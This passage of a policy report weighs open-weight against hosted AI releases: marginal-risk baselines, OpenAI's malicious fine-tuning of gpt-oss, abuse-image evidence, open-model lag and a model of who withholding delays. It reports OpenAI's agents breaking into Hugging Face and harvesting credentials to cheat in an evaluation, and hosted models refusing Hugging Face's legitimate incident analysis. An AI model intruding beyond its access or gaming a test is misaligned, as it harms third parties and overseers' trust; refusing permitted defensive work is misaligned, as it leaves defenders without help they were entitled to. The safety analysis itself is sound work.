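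Fingerprints identify a model instead of its output, so investigators can compare a derivative with known models to infer which one it came from. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that people can defeat fingerprinting with some effort, but expect it to make anonymous misuse harder. Fingerprinting is most useful when a derivative is on a public platform or behind an app that investigators can test. If the derivative stays on a gang's computer, investigators have nothing to compare until they seize the machine.

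### Defences at the point of harm

Some defenders can act without knowing which model a misuser has. For instance, a person may have to order DNA from a company to make a virus or toxin from a design. The company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences, check who the customer is, and refuse to supply the DNA. Tse and colleagues include mandatory checks of this kind among the measures that make society more resilient.

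Screening DNA orders is equally useful whether the buyer's plan came from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook. But it covers only suppliers that do it, and comparing orders with known threats may miss a new one. It also can't detect planning that never leads to an order, or work with material that a laboratory already has.

Network security can likewise catch an attacker without help from the model's developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. According to Kumari, in *Decoded*, the agents spent a weekend moving through internal systems and collected credentials. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets but no sign that anyone had altered its public models. A similar attack with an open-weight model would have left similar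 traces on the network. Hugging Face's defences limited the damage but did not prevent the break-in, and a smaller organisation may have nobody monitoring its network over a weekend.

Social networks and web hosts can remove abusive images after someone posts them. They can find copies of a known image by comparing uploads with a database, but a newly generated image won't be in it. To find new images, they depend on software that recognises such content or on reports from victims. Removal limits the spread, but the victim may already have suffered, and images that people exchange privately may never reach a moderator.

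Banks are in a better position because fraud usually has to end in a payment they can delay. But their first chance to intervene comes when a customer is about to lose money.

### Who can still be caught

The table applies these controls to five kinds of user.

| User | Who may notice misuse | What they can do | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee using a company's private copy | The employer, if it keeps logs | Withdraw access, correct the system | Use of another copy at home |
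| Casual user of an online image tool | The hosting company, if it monitors | Block the request, close the account | The same request to a more permissive host |
| Fraud gang with a small model on its own computer | Banks and victims | Stop payments, inform the police | The preparation and most failed attempts |
| Skilled team running a very large model on rented machines | The machines' owner, usually after a tip | End the rental, preserve payment records | The requests and answers |
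| Person planning a biological attack with a private copy | A DNA supplier, if the plan requires an order | Refuse the order, alert the authorities | Planning before the order |

Built-in safeguards are therefore the only defences that the developer itself still controls, but other parties can still apply their own. A hosting company can provide nearly all of detection and response for the people who use it, if it chooses to. People who run a small private copy can prepare unobserved, and others can usually detect them only when they try to buy something, enter a network, publish an image or take money. A developer that wants to count on other parties' controls needs evidence before release that hosts actually monitor, and AI Forensics' findings suggest that it should not assume they do.

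## The marginal-risk comparison between open and hosted models

Losing detection and response matters only to the extent that they would have prevented harm. If a fraud gang can already run a model that writes convincing bank warnings, another downloadable model with the same ability makes little difference to its victims. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do. Any estimate of it depends on which existing tools the analyst uses as the baseline.

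### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for this comparison. They adapted them from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding how to protect it. For the gang that poses as a bank, the steps are:

1. Identify the threat. "Fraud" is too vague. The analyst has to say who the offenders are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
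2. Estimate the existing risk without open models. Gangs sent false bank warnings long before language models could write them.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters, banks' checks on payments and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Given those defences, how much more fraud would open models cause?
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk. Banks might improve their filters, perhaps with the help of open models.
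6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues count weak monitoring and the inability to withdraw a model among five properties that set open models apart. An analyst who compares an open model with a hosted one has to include the provider's monitoring among the existing defences in step 3. Misuse that this monitoring would have stopped counts as marginal risk in step 4. Because the developer can't withdraw or correct an open model, new defences in step 5 have to come from banks, hosting companies and others who don't depend on the developer. Missing logs also add to the uncertainty in step 6. An analyst who compares the open model only with a web search leaves out the provider's monitoring.

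Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each of a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They argued that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk, though they did not call the studies wrong. It is fair to hold someone who claims that a release is dangerous to this standard, but a developer who claims that a release is safe should have to meet it too, because a lack of evidence for added risk doesn't show that the added risk is small.

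"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" assesses the marginal risk of two threats and reaches opposite conclusions. It rates the risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. It rates the risk from sexual images of people who had not consented as considerable, and finds no easy defence.

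Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not cover a release's benefits or what people lose if the developer withholds the weights, and that it can't account for harms nobody has foreseen.

### One threat against three baselines

Suppose someone wants to make a fake sexual image of a former partner, and a developer is about to publish the weights of a new image model.

Without any such model, a web search would lead this person to photo-editing software and instructions. People have long made fake sexual images this way, and Kapoor and colleagues mention a Telegram bot that used older AI techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But editing a photograph convincingly takes skill. An open image model adapted for the purpose can imitate a particular person with much less skill, so it adds a lot of risk beyond this baseline.

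The answer changes if the baseline includes existing open-weight models. Many capable image models already run on a laptop or even a phone, so a new one of similar quality would help this person very little. A model that produced more realistic images or the first convincing videos could still help a lot.

If the baseline is a hosted version of the new model, the provider can block the request, close the account and perhaps identify the user. Publishing the weights removes these obstacles. How much risk this adds depends on how well the provider's controls work in practice. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, and AI Forensics' tests of image tools on Hugging Face found that the host could have monitored requests but mostly didn't.

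In an invented example that illustrates the difference, 1,000 people want to make such an image, and 450 of them would succeed with the new model's weights.

| Baseline | People who succeed without the new weights | People added by the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and photo-editing software | 50 | 400 |
| Existing open-weight models | 400 | 50 |
| Hosted version of the new model, with no open-weight alternative | 150 | 300 |

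A developer could truthfully report any of these three results. But people who fail with the hosted model can turn to existing open-weight models, so at least 400 would succeed even if the developer kept the new weights private. Publishing the weights would therefore let at most 50 more people succeed, not 300.

Suppose the existing open-weight models were much worse, and only 60 people could succeed with them. If the developer hosted the new model, between 150 and 210 people would succeed, depending on how many of those 60 could also succeed with the hosted model. Publishing the weights instead would add at least 240 more. Monitoring a new model prevents the most harm when the model can do something that no unmonitored model can do nearly as well.

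Counting people also leaves out how much each person does. In the table, someone who is banned by a provider after making three images counts as a success, just like someone who makes thousands with a private copy.

For other threats, a provider's monitoring may be a weaker defence. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a request to find flaws in a program is not necessarily misuse, because programmers need to find them too. If a provider can't tell which users are attackers, a hosted model that finds flaws may be little safer than an open one.

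A baseline can become outdated, as in biology. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to information for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that tests in biology and cybersecurity usually compare a model with internet searches. It suggests that comparing the model with other available models could be more useful for a particular release.

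### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with open-weight and hosted models before it released the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* explains that the company treated this comparison as more important than in earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. OpenAI tested the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in its planned release form and after malicious fine-tuning.

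The researchers imagined a skilled team with a computing budget of at least a million dollars that could collect specialist data and retrain an existing model, but could not build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To imitate this team, they first made a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained separate versions for biology and cyberattacks.

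For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while it worked, and gave it questions and exercises in spotting mistakes in laboratory instructions. For cyberattacks, they used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which a player must break into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. The model could run commands on a computer and search the web, but the researchers blocked sites that contained the solutions.

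They compared the biology version with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. They also compared it with a version of o3, one of OpenAI's hosted models, that did not refuse requests. For cyberattacks, they compared gpt-oss only with the ordinary o3, which refused 0.7% of the requests.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
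|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts seldom write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems with unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better than the others |

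The models can also be compared with human experts, whose baseline on the long-answer questions was about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts. It still scored below the experts' baseline of 54% at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped OpenAI run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web search. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests.

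The cyber training achieved little. The model's score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. The researchers also built five simulated computer networks in which a model had to carry out an attack from start to finish. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of these attacks without hints. They failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a good approach too soon, which training on hacking puzzles did not fix.

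The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. They noted that a well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live network. The organisation under attack can notice repeated failures even if the developer can't, so this kind of detection still works after the developer releases the weights.

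OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological risk but would not substantially advance what people could do. This conclusion and its wider assessment of threats and safeguards contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### What the test scores leave out

Test scores measure what a model can do, not whether anyone would notice its misuse. To represent a misuser who had got past the safeguards, OpenAI's biology tests used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. But OpenAI can monitor use of the hosted o3, but not of a private copy of gpt-oss. Even if the two models had scored the same, publishing gpt-oss would have given misusers a way to use those capabilities unmonitored. The comparison with o3 therefore understates the marginal risk.

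The comparison with other open-weight models doesn't have this fault, because their developers can't monitor private copies either. The researchers did not give the rival models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what a skilled team could do with them and overstated the risk that gpt-oss adds. This comparison is therefore the better argument for OpenAI's decision, although gpt-oss was clearly ahead on the test with unpublished laboratory procedures even before its harmful training.

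The comparison with o3 was still useful as a check on absolute risk. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that was weaker than o3 would presumably be below the threshold too. OpenAI had already treated another of its hosted products, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached it.

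Tse and colleagues suggest setting lower capability thresholds for open-weight models to account for the loss of monitoring, because the same dangerous ability is more likely to lead to misuse that nobody stops. This seems right in principle, but how much lower the thresholds should be depends on how much misuse providers catch, which nobody outside those companies knows.

The comparison also covers only models available in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning tests, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 followed in January 2026 with leading web search results. Moonshot AI has since published the stronger Kimi K3. The comparison can't show that any of these newer models is safe, and gpt-oss adds less to what people can do today than it did when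 it was released.

The hosted baseline has risen as well. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer that compared only abilities could describe any weaker open-weight model as adding no risk. That would ignore the controls on the hosted model, which are a major reason for hosting it.

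### Small increases that add up

Suppose each new release raises the expected number of serious incidents by 5% over the level just before it. Every developer can report a small marginal risk, but after 15 releases the expected number has more than doubled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how increases that each look acceptable can compound into a substantial rise in total risk.

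*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* attributes the problem to the choice of baseline. A pre-AI baseline stays fixed, for example at the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises as developers release stronger ones. In the example, the fifteenth developer would report an increase of 5% against a post-AI baseline and about 108% against a pre-AI one. The paper finds that developers often don't make clear which they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds that developers use different baselines, and warns that total risk can rise undetected.

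However, a fixed baseline counts risks that would exist anyway as the newest model's. If the earlier 14 models are open-weight, stopping the fifteenth prevents only the last 5%. The moving baseline better estimates what a single decision will change, but it can't show when the total risk has become too high. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* therefore argued that companies or regulators should first decide how much total risk is tolerable, then measure marginal risk against that limit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* likewise rejects judging an open-weight release only by comparison with the developer's previous one. In their own study, OpenAI's researchers also urged developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

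Percentages can also mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A small percentage increase in bank fraud could add thousands of victims, while the same increase in a very rare crime might add none in most years.

Combined risk is a more serious problem for open weights. If several hosted models together turn out to be too dangerous, their providers can still reduce the total risk, but published weights become a permanent part of the baseline against which every later release is judged.

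### Refusing to release when equivalents exist

A developer can reply that withholding its weights would achieve little if people can already download an equally capable model. People seeking to misuse a model would use the other one, while a hospital or university might lose access to a model that suited it better. This argument is strong when a close equivalent is available.

Some companies have used similar reasoning to decide how strictly to protect their models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, provided this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also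 promised to remain more protective than the competitor and to acknowledge the change publicly.

Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can judge marginal risk reliably. A company may overestimate a competitor's model if it relies on the competitor's claims, or underestimate the competitor's safeguards if some are secret. In either case, it may wrongly conclude that its own safeguards make no difference. An open-weight competitor is easier to assess because anyone can test the weights, but a fair comparison still takes a lot of work, as the gpt-oss study shows.

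Models with similar average scores may also differ in ways that matter to someone who wants to misuse them. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that one model might be easier to retrain, cheaper to run or less likely to invent false information. A new model that matches an existing one but fits on an ordinary laptop could reach people who couldn't run the older one. Williams and colleagues add that someone might combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either would allow alone.

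A new model can also increase harm by reaching more users, even if it has no new abilities. Williams and colleagues give the example of harmful advice to people with mental health problems, which becomes more common as more people use a model with weak safeguards. Wider use adds less to the risk from a determined criminal gang, which needs only one suitable model, than to the risk from people who misuse whatever model they happen to have installed.

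The argument that releasing a model's weights adds little risk because an equivalent model is already available is strongest when that equivalent is also open-weight. If the only equivalent is hosted, its provider may be monitoring for misuse and can withdraw the model. A developer that publishes weights because a hosted competitor has the same abilities makes those abilities permanently available without monitoring.

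Even if the reply is correct for each developer, it can lead to a bad outcome for everyone. Suppose four companies have equally strong, unreleased models. The first to publish its weights will add 20 serious incidents a year, and each later one will add only one. After the first release, the other three can truthfully say that theirs will make little difference. But before it, each company may expect another to publish soon and use that as a reason to go first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count their competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If all four agreed to wait, they would prevent 23 incidents a year, although any company that published last would see itself as responsible for only one.

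How long such an agreement would be worth keeping depends on how soon someone outside it could produce an equivalent.

### Child sexual abuse images

The best evidence of actual misuse concerns images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that works to find such images and have them removed from the internet. In *Harm without limits*, published in March 2026, it reports that its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. They also found 3,443 AI-generated videos that year, compared with 13 in 2024.

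The overall total rose much more slowly, by 14%, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If both years' totals include the videos, the number of still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. This fall may reflect changes in the search more than changes in what offenders did. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that its video count depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. It also notes that many more open-source video models became available in 2025.

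Reports to the charity that contained realistic AI-generated abuse images rose from 193 in 2024 to 491 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). These figures leave out images that offenders keep on their own devices or exchange through encrypted services, so the charity believes the true scale is larger.

The counts don't show which model produced each image, but the charity's analysts also observe what offenders tell each other. They call open-source models offenders' "tool of choice" because offenders can adapt them, run them privately and avoid moderation. On one hidden forum in December 2025, they found 202 models adapted for making abuse images, including some that imitated identified victims.

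Offenders on some of these forums advise each other not to use cloud-based models, and some forums ban members who do. They worry that a company might keep their data and trace them. They prefer private copies even though the charity estimates that open-source models are several months behind commercial ones, which is unusually direct evidence that detection deters misuse. But this evidence comes from people who take care to hide, and the requests to AI Forensics' dummy tools showed that others are less cautious.

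The marginal risk here is high compared with the older baseline of photo-editing software. Offenders can use these models to make sexual images of children who were never physically abused, and new images of survivors whose abuse ended years ago. These images do additional harm to real people, even if the offender could have found other illegal images. The release of these models may therefore have added considerable harm, even though AI-generated material is still a small share of all the abuse images the charity handles.

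It is less clear what another image model would add, since offenders already have many. The greatest concern is therefore a model that can produce new kinds of material, as the sudden rise in videos suggests.

### Thinner evidence for biology and cyberattacks

There is much less public evidence that people have used open-weight models for serious biological or cyber misuse. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether they used open models. Models have since become far better at programming, so the lack of evidence in 2024 is a poor guide to what attackers do now.

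People market many derivative models on Hugging Face for cyberattacks, so there is a supply of such models and perhaps a demand. This doesn't show how many attacks anyone has carried out with them, or whether those attacks would have failed with other tools. Much of the detailed public evidence about AI-assisted hacking, such as Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, comes from hosted models, because the provider could read the attackers' requests.

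The evidence on biological misuse has a similar gap. Anthropic could describe scientists' work on dangerous viruses because it had their conversations with Claude, but nobody has such records for privately run copies of open models. A plan for a biological attack may also leave no public trace, unlike an abusive image that circulates, so the difference in evidence between the two doesn't show how much less common biological misuse is.

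Tests of a model's capabilities do not show what people have done with it. The gpt-oss study measured whether a model could answer difficult biology questions, but did not measure whether anyone with the model had come closer to making a weapon. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

Research on terrorism gives some reason to doubt the worst predictions. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes many of the expected terrorist uses of AI as still hypothetical. It argues that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, accessible, reliable and easily adapted technology to highly sophisticated inventions. That makes an elaborate biological attack with AI seem less likely in the near future. But downloadable models are already cheap and easy to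 adapt, so terrorists could turn to them as the models become more reliable.

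## Who is delayed when weights are withheld

A provider's logs and bans affect only the people who use its hosted model. The provider cannot see anyone who uses a comparable model that nobody monitors, perhaps by downloading a rival's weights or stealing the provider's own. Keeping a model hosted therefore preserves detection only until each misuser finds a substitute. That may take a state-backed hacking unit weeks, and someone who acts on impulse may never look for one.

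### How far open-weight models trail

The easiest substitute to get is a comparable model that somebody else has published. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that such models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyberattacks, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

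The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as web security and cryptography. Some are suitable for a data analyst with little knowledge of security, while the hardest normally require a specialist with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

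The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One imitates a company with about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few such networks. The networks also lack defenders who might notice the attack.

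The true lag may be slightly shorter than AISI's figures, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. The lag may also grow. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the July comparison could not show how soon open-weight models would match them. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a different cyber measure, so the lag is not clearly shrinking.

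In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model in general ability, using an index that combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This method favours open-weight models, because an open-weight model counts as a match even if it scores higher in only 5% of repeated estimates. If its estimated score had to be higher than the leading model's, the lag would be six months.

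Epoch gives two reasons why even that may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen, perhaps because the developers tune them more heavily to public tests. Closed laboratories sometimes keep their strongest models to themselves, and the index can't include a model that nobody outside has tested.

These figures compare release dates, but a misuser may also have to wait for a model they can run. Somebody without 64 accelerators can't run Kimi K3 on the day its weights appear. But Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of the best models within a year. A thief who copies a developer's weights does not have to wait for a rival's release.

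Price also matters, because many misusers need repeated attempts. At advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Seventy runs with V4-Pro would cost about as much as one with Opus, though each would probably make less progress. AISI did not buy access from the models' own developers, so real computing costs may differ.

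The lag also limits how long a developer can delay people by withholding its weights. A company with the strongest model may delay them by about half a year. Z.AI's weights have been the substitute people wait for when other developers withhold theirs, so withholding its next model could lengthen the lag.

### Three groups with different substitutes

An average lag does not show differences between the people who are waiting. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model that treats three groups separately.

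Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can get a comparable model by stealing weights, training their own model on a hosted model's answers, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect their own systems and software, often with little money.

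The model assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding a substitute in any short period, expressed as a yearly rate, λ. The average wait is then 1/λ years. If there are several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. For example, if theft alone would take two years on average (a rate of 0.5) and a rival's release would take one year (a rate of 1), the combined rate is 1.5 and the average wait is eight months.

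If we divide the time up to t into n equal steps, the chance of finding no substitute in a given step is about 1 − λt/n, so the chance of still having none at time t is about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

Now let q be the usefulness of the model to the group. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, and people can use them at once, the group has capability q. If the developer withholds them, the group's expected capability at time t is q multiplied by the chance that it has found a substitute, or q(1 − e^(−λt)). Release therefore adds the difference:

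q − q(1 − e^(−λt)) = q·e^(−λt)

Commey's standard example sets λ at 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders. For opportunistic attackers, Commey treats it as close to zero. With q set to 1 for everyone, the calculation after one year is:

- **Skilled attackers:** e^(−0.95) is about 0.39. There is a 61% chance that they have found a substitute anyway, so release adds 0.39.
- **Defenders:** e^(−0.70) is about 0.50. They are slower to find a substitute, so release adds more.
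- **Opportunistic attackers:** e⁰ is 1. They would have had nothing without the release, so it gives them the model's full usefulness.

| Time since release | Added for skilled attackers | Added for defenders | Added for opportunistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| One year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Two years | 0.15 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Commey chose these rates to illustrate how the effects combine and did not estimate them from data. Nobody has measured how long any of the three groups takes to find a substitute. The release lags don't measure this either, because a group may find a substitute without waiting for a public release, or may need months to put a published model to use.

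### When withholding favours skilled attackers

Withholding gives skilled attackers an advantage over defenders exactly when the attackers find substitutes faster (have a higher λ). In Commey's example, skilled attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, so withholding gives the attackers an average lead of about four and a half months. With these rates, defenders would still find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

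If the model is equally useful to both groups, the same condition means that release adds more for defenders at any later date. If usefulness differs, release adds more for defenders only when

q(defenders)/q(attackers) > e^(−(λ(attackers) − λ(defenders))t)

Commey's fuller example makes the model slightly more useful to skilled attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). Release then adds more for attackers during the first seven months and more for defenders after that. In a more extreme case, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model. After a year, release has still added more for attackers (0.68) than for defenders (0.61).

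The condition can also fail outright. Suppose skilled attackers have a rate of 0.2 and defenders have a rate of 1.5, because defenders can legally buy a comparable product. After a year, release adds 0.82 for the attackers and 0.22 for the defenders.

For a widely sold model, this last case may be the realistic one. Most programmers who want help finding flaws in their own software can pay for a hosted model. In Commey's standard example, defenders have no useful access until they find a substitute. This assumption fits a hospital that is not allowed to send its data to an outside company, or a small firm that doesn't qualify for a restricted model such as Claude Mythos 5.2. It fits much less well where the provider accepts both the customer and the task.

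The skilled attackers' lead may be overstated too. Commey counts access bought through an intermediary as a substitute, and treats any substitute as permanent once somebody has it. But a provider can discover a reseller and close its accounts, as Anthropic did repeatedly, and until then it may have records of what the reseller's customers asked. The provider can't cut off access or keep such records when attackers use stolen weights or a rival's published model.

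### Why the comparison does not settle the policy

Comparing only skilled attackers with defenders leaves out opportunistic attackers, who gain the most from release. If a unit of capability lets any attacker cause as much harm as it lets a defender prevent, then on the figures for one year, release prevents 0.50 units of harm and causes 1.39. For release to break even, defenders would have to prevent almost three times as much harm with each unit as attackers cause.

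If opportunistic attackers do only a tenth as much harm with each unit, perhaps because they are clumsy, the harm falls to 0.49 and release is very slightly better than withholding. That advantage disappears if the calculation includes any penalty for being unable to take the weights back. The values for harm and protection are invented, but a modest change in one unmeasured number can reverse the answer.

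The figure for opportunistic attackers depends on what other developers do. If a rival publishes equally good weights after six months, everyone in the three groups who can run them gets a substitute on the same day. From then on, the first developer's decision hardly matters to any of them, and the 1.00 in the table falls to almost zero. Commey's model leaves out events that affect several groups at once, as Commey acknowledges. This omission is serious because, given the measured lags, opportunistic attackers may well be waiting for months rather than forever.

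Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. That state loses nothing if the weights are withheld, but defenders may be weaker without them. Even so, release is better only if its yearly benefits, minus the yearly harm from new opportunistic misuse, outweigh its one-time losses. Commey discounts the future by 35% a year, so release would need a net gain of more than 35 every year to justify a permanent loss of 100.

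The full model compares four policies: hosted or gated access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with almost none. In the standard example, early access for defenders does best, narrowly ahead of open weights with safeguards, and hosted access comes third. The best waiting period before public release is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation, partly because the model's maximum was two years.

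Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and open weights with minimal safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Narrowing the ranges of the inputs lowered hosted access's share to 7.7%, and widening them raised it to 32.3%.

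The result depended more on how harmful opportunistic misuse was than on how quickly skilled attackers found substitutes. Hosted access came out ahead in 2.5% of the combinations in which opportunistic misuse was least harmful and 38.2% of those in which it was most harmful. It came out ahead in 25.3% of the combinations in the quarter where skilled attackers found substitutes most slowly and 12.9% in the quarter where they found them fastest. Much of the benefit of withholding weights may therefore come from keeping the technology from less determined people, which is not addressed by the common argument that a determined state will get it anyway.

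The standard example assumes that default safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though skilled users can remove them. It also assumes that a hosted or gated model permits only 4% as much opportunistic misuse as weights without safeguards. That would make the provider's controls extremely effective, and no public evidence supports so precise a figure. If providers miss far more misuse than this, withholding weights prevents less harm than the example implies.

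Withholding can also give defenders time to prepare, which AISI describes as one reason the lag matters. But defenders benefit only if they finish before attackers catch up. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to put protection in place, while skilled attackers find a substitute in three months. Defenders with a year's exclusive access have only an 11% chance of being protected first. Longer exclusive access would barely help, because the attackers would usually have a substitute long before it ended.

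### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

Hugging Face's security team ran into one of the problems with hosted access in July 2026, while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes what happened.

The intruders had performed thousands of automated actions on temporary machines, and the team had a log of more than 17,000 events. The team needed to work out the order of events, identify the passwords and access keys the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Reading the log by hand would have been slow, so it wanted to use AI agents.

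The work involved sending models large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the hosted models the team tried first blocked it. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the work there.

Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The log contained stolen credentials, which stayed on the company's systems because it ran the model locally.

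Hugging Face did not yet know that the intruders were OpenAI's models. OpenAI later explained that the models had been looking for information to help them cheat in an evaluation. Commey notes that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models it was testing. The attacking models therefore had looser restrictions, for a time, than the models the defenders were trying to use.

This is good evidence that a provider's controls can obstruct legitimate work when time is short. It also shows a benefit of open weights that better filters alone would not provide. Even if a filter had recognised the investigators, they would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company.

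This case is weaker evidence for publishing the strongest models. GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by several months, yet it was good enough for this job. Z.AI had already published its weights, so Hugging Face could download them and finish the work even though the leading companies withheld theirs. A defender with a harder task might need a stronger model, but this case doesn't show how often that happens.

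It also does not show how much GLM-5.2 contributed compared with other tools. Commey points out that nobody ran a matched test on the same records, measured how often hosted models refuse such work, or recorded how long a provider would take to grant an exception. Hugging Face also has unusual expertise and computing power. A hospital with two IT staff might have been unable to set up the model during an attack, even with the weights freely available.

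Providers could solve part of the problem without releasing any weights. Commey suggests an emergency mode for identified investigators, with separate workspaces and records that nobody can secretly alter. Important organisations could also keep a tested model, perhaps supplied privately by a developer, on their own machines. Hugging Face recommended having such a model ready before an attack, and said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

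People disagree about how far the example extends. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, called this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

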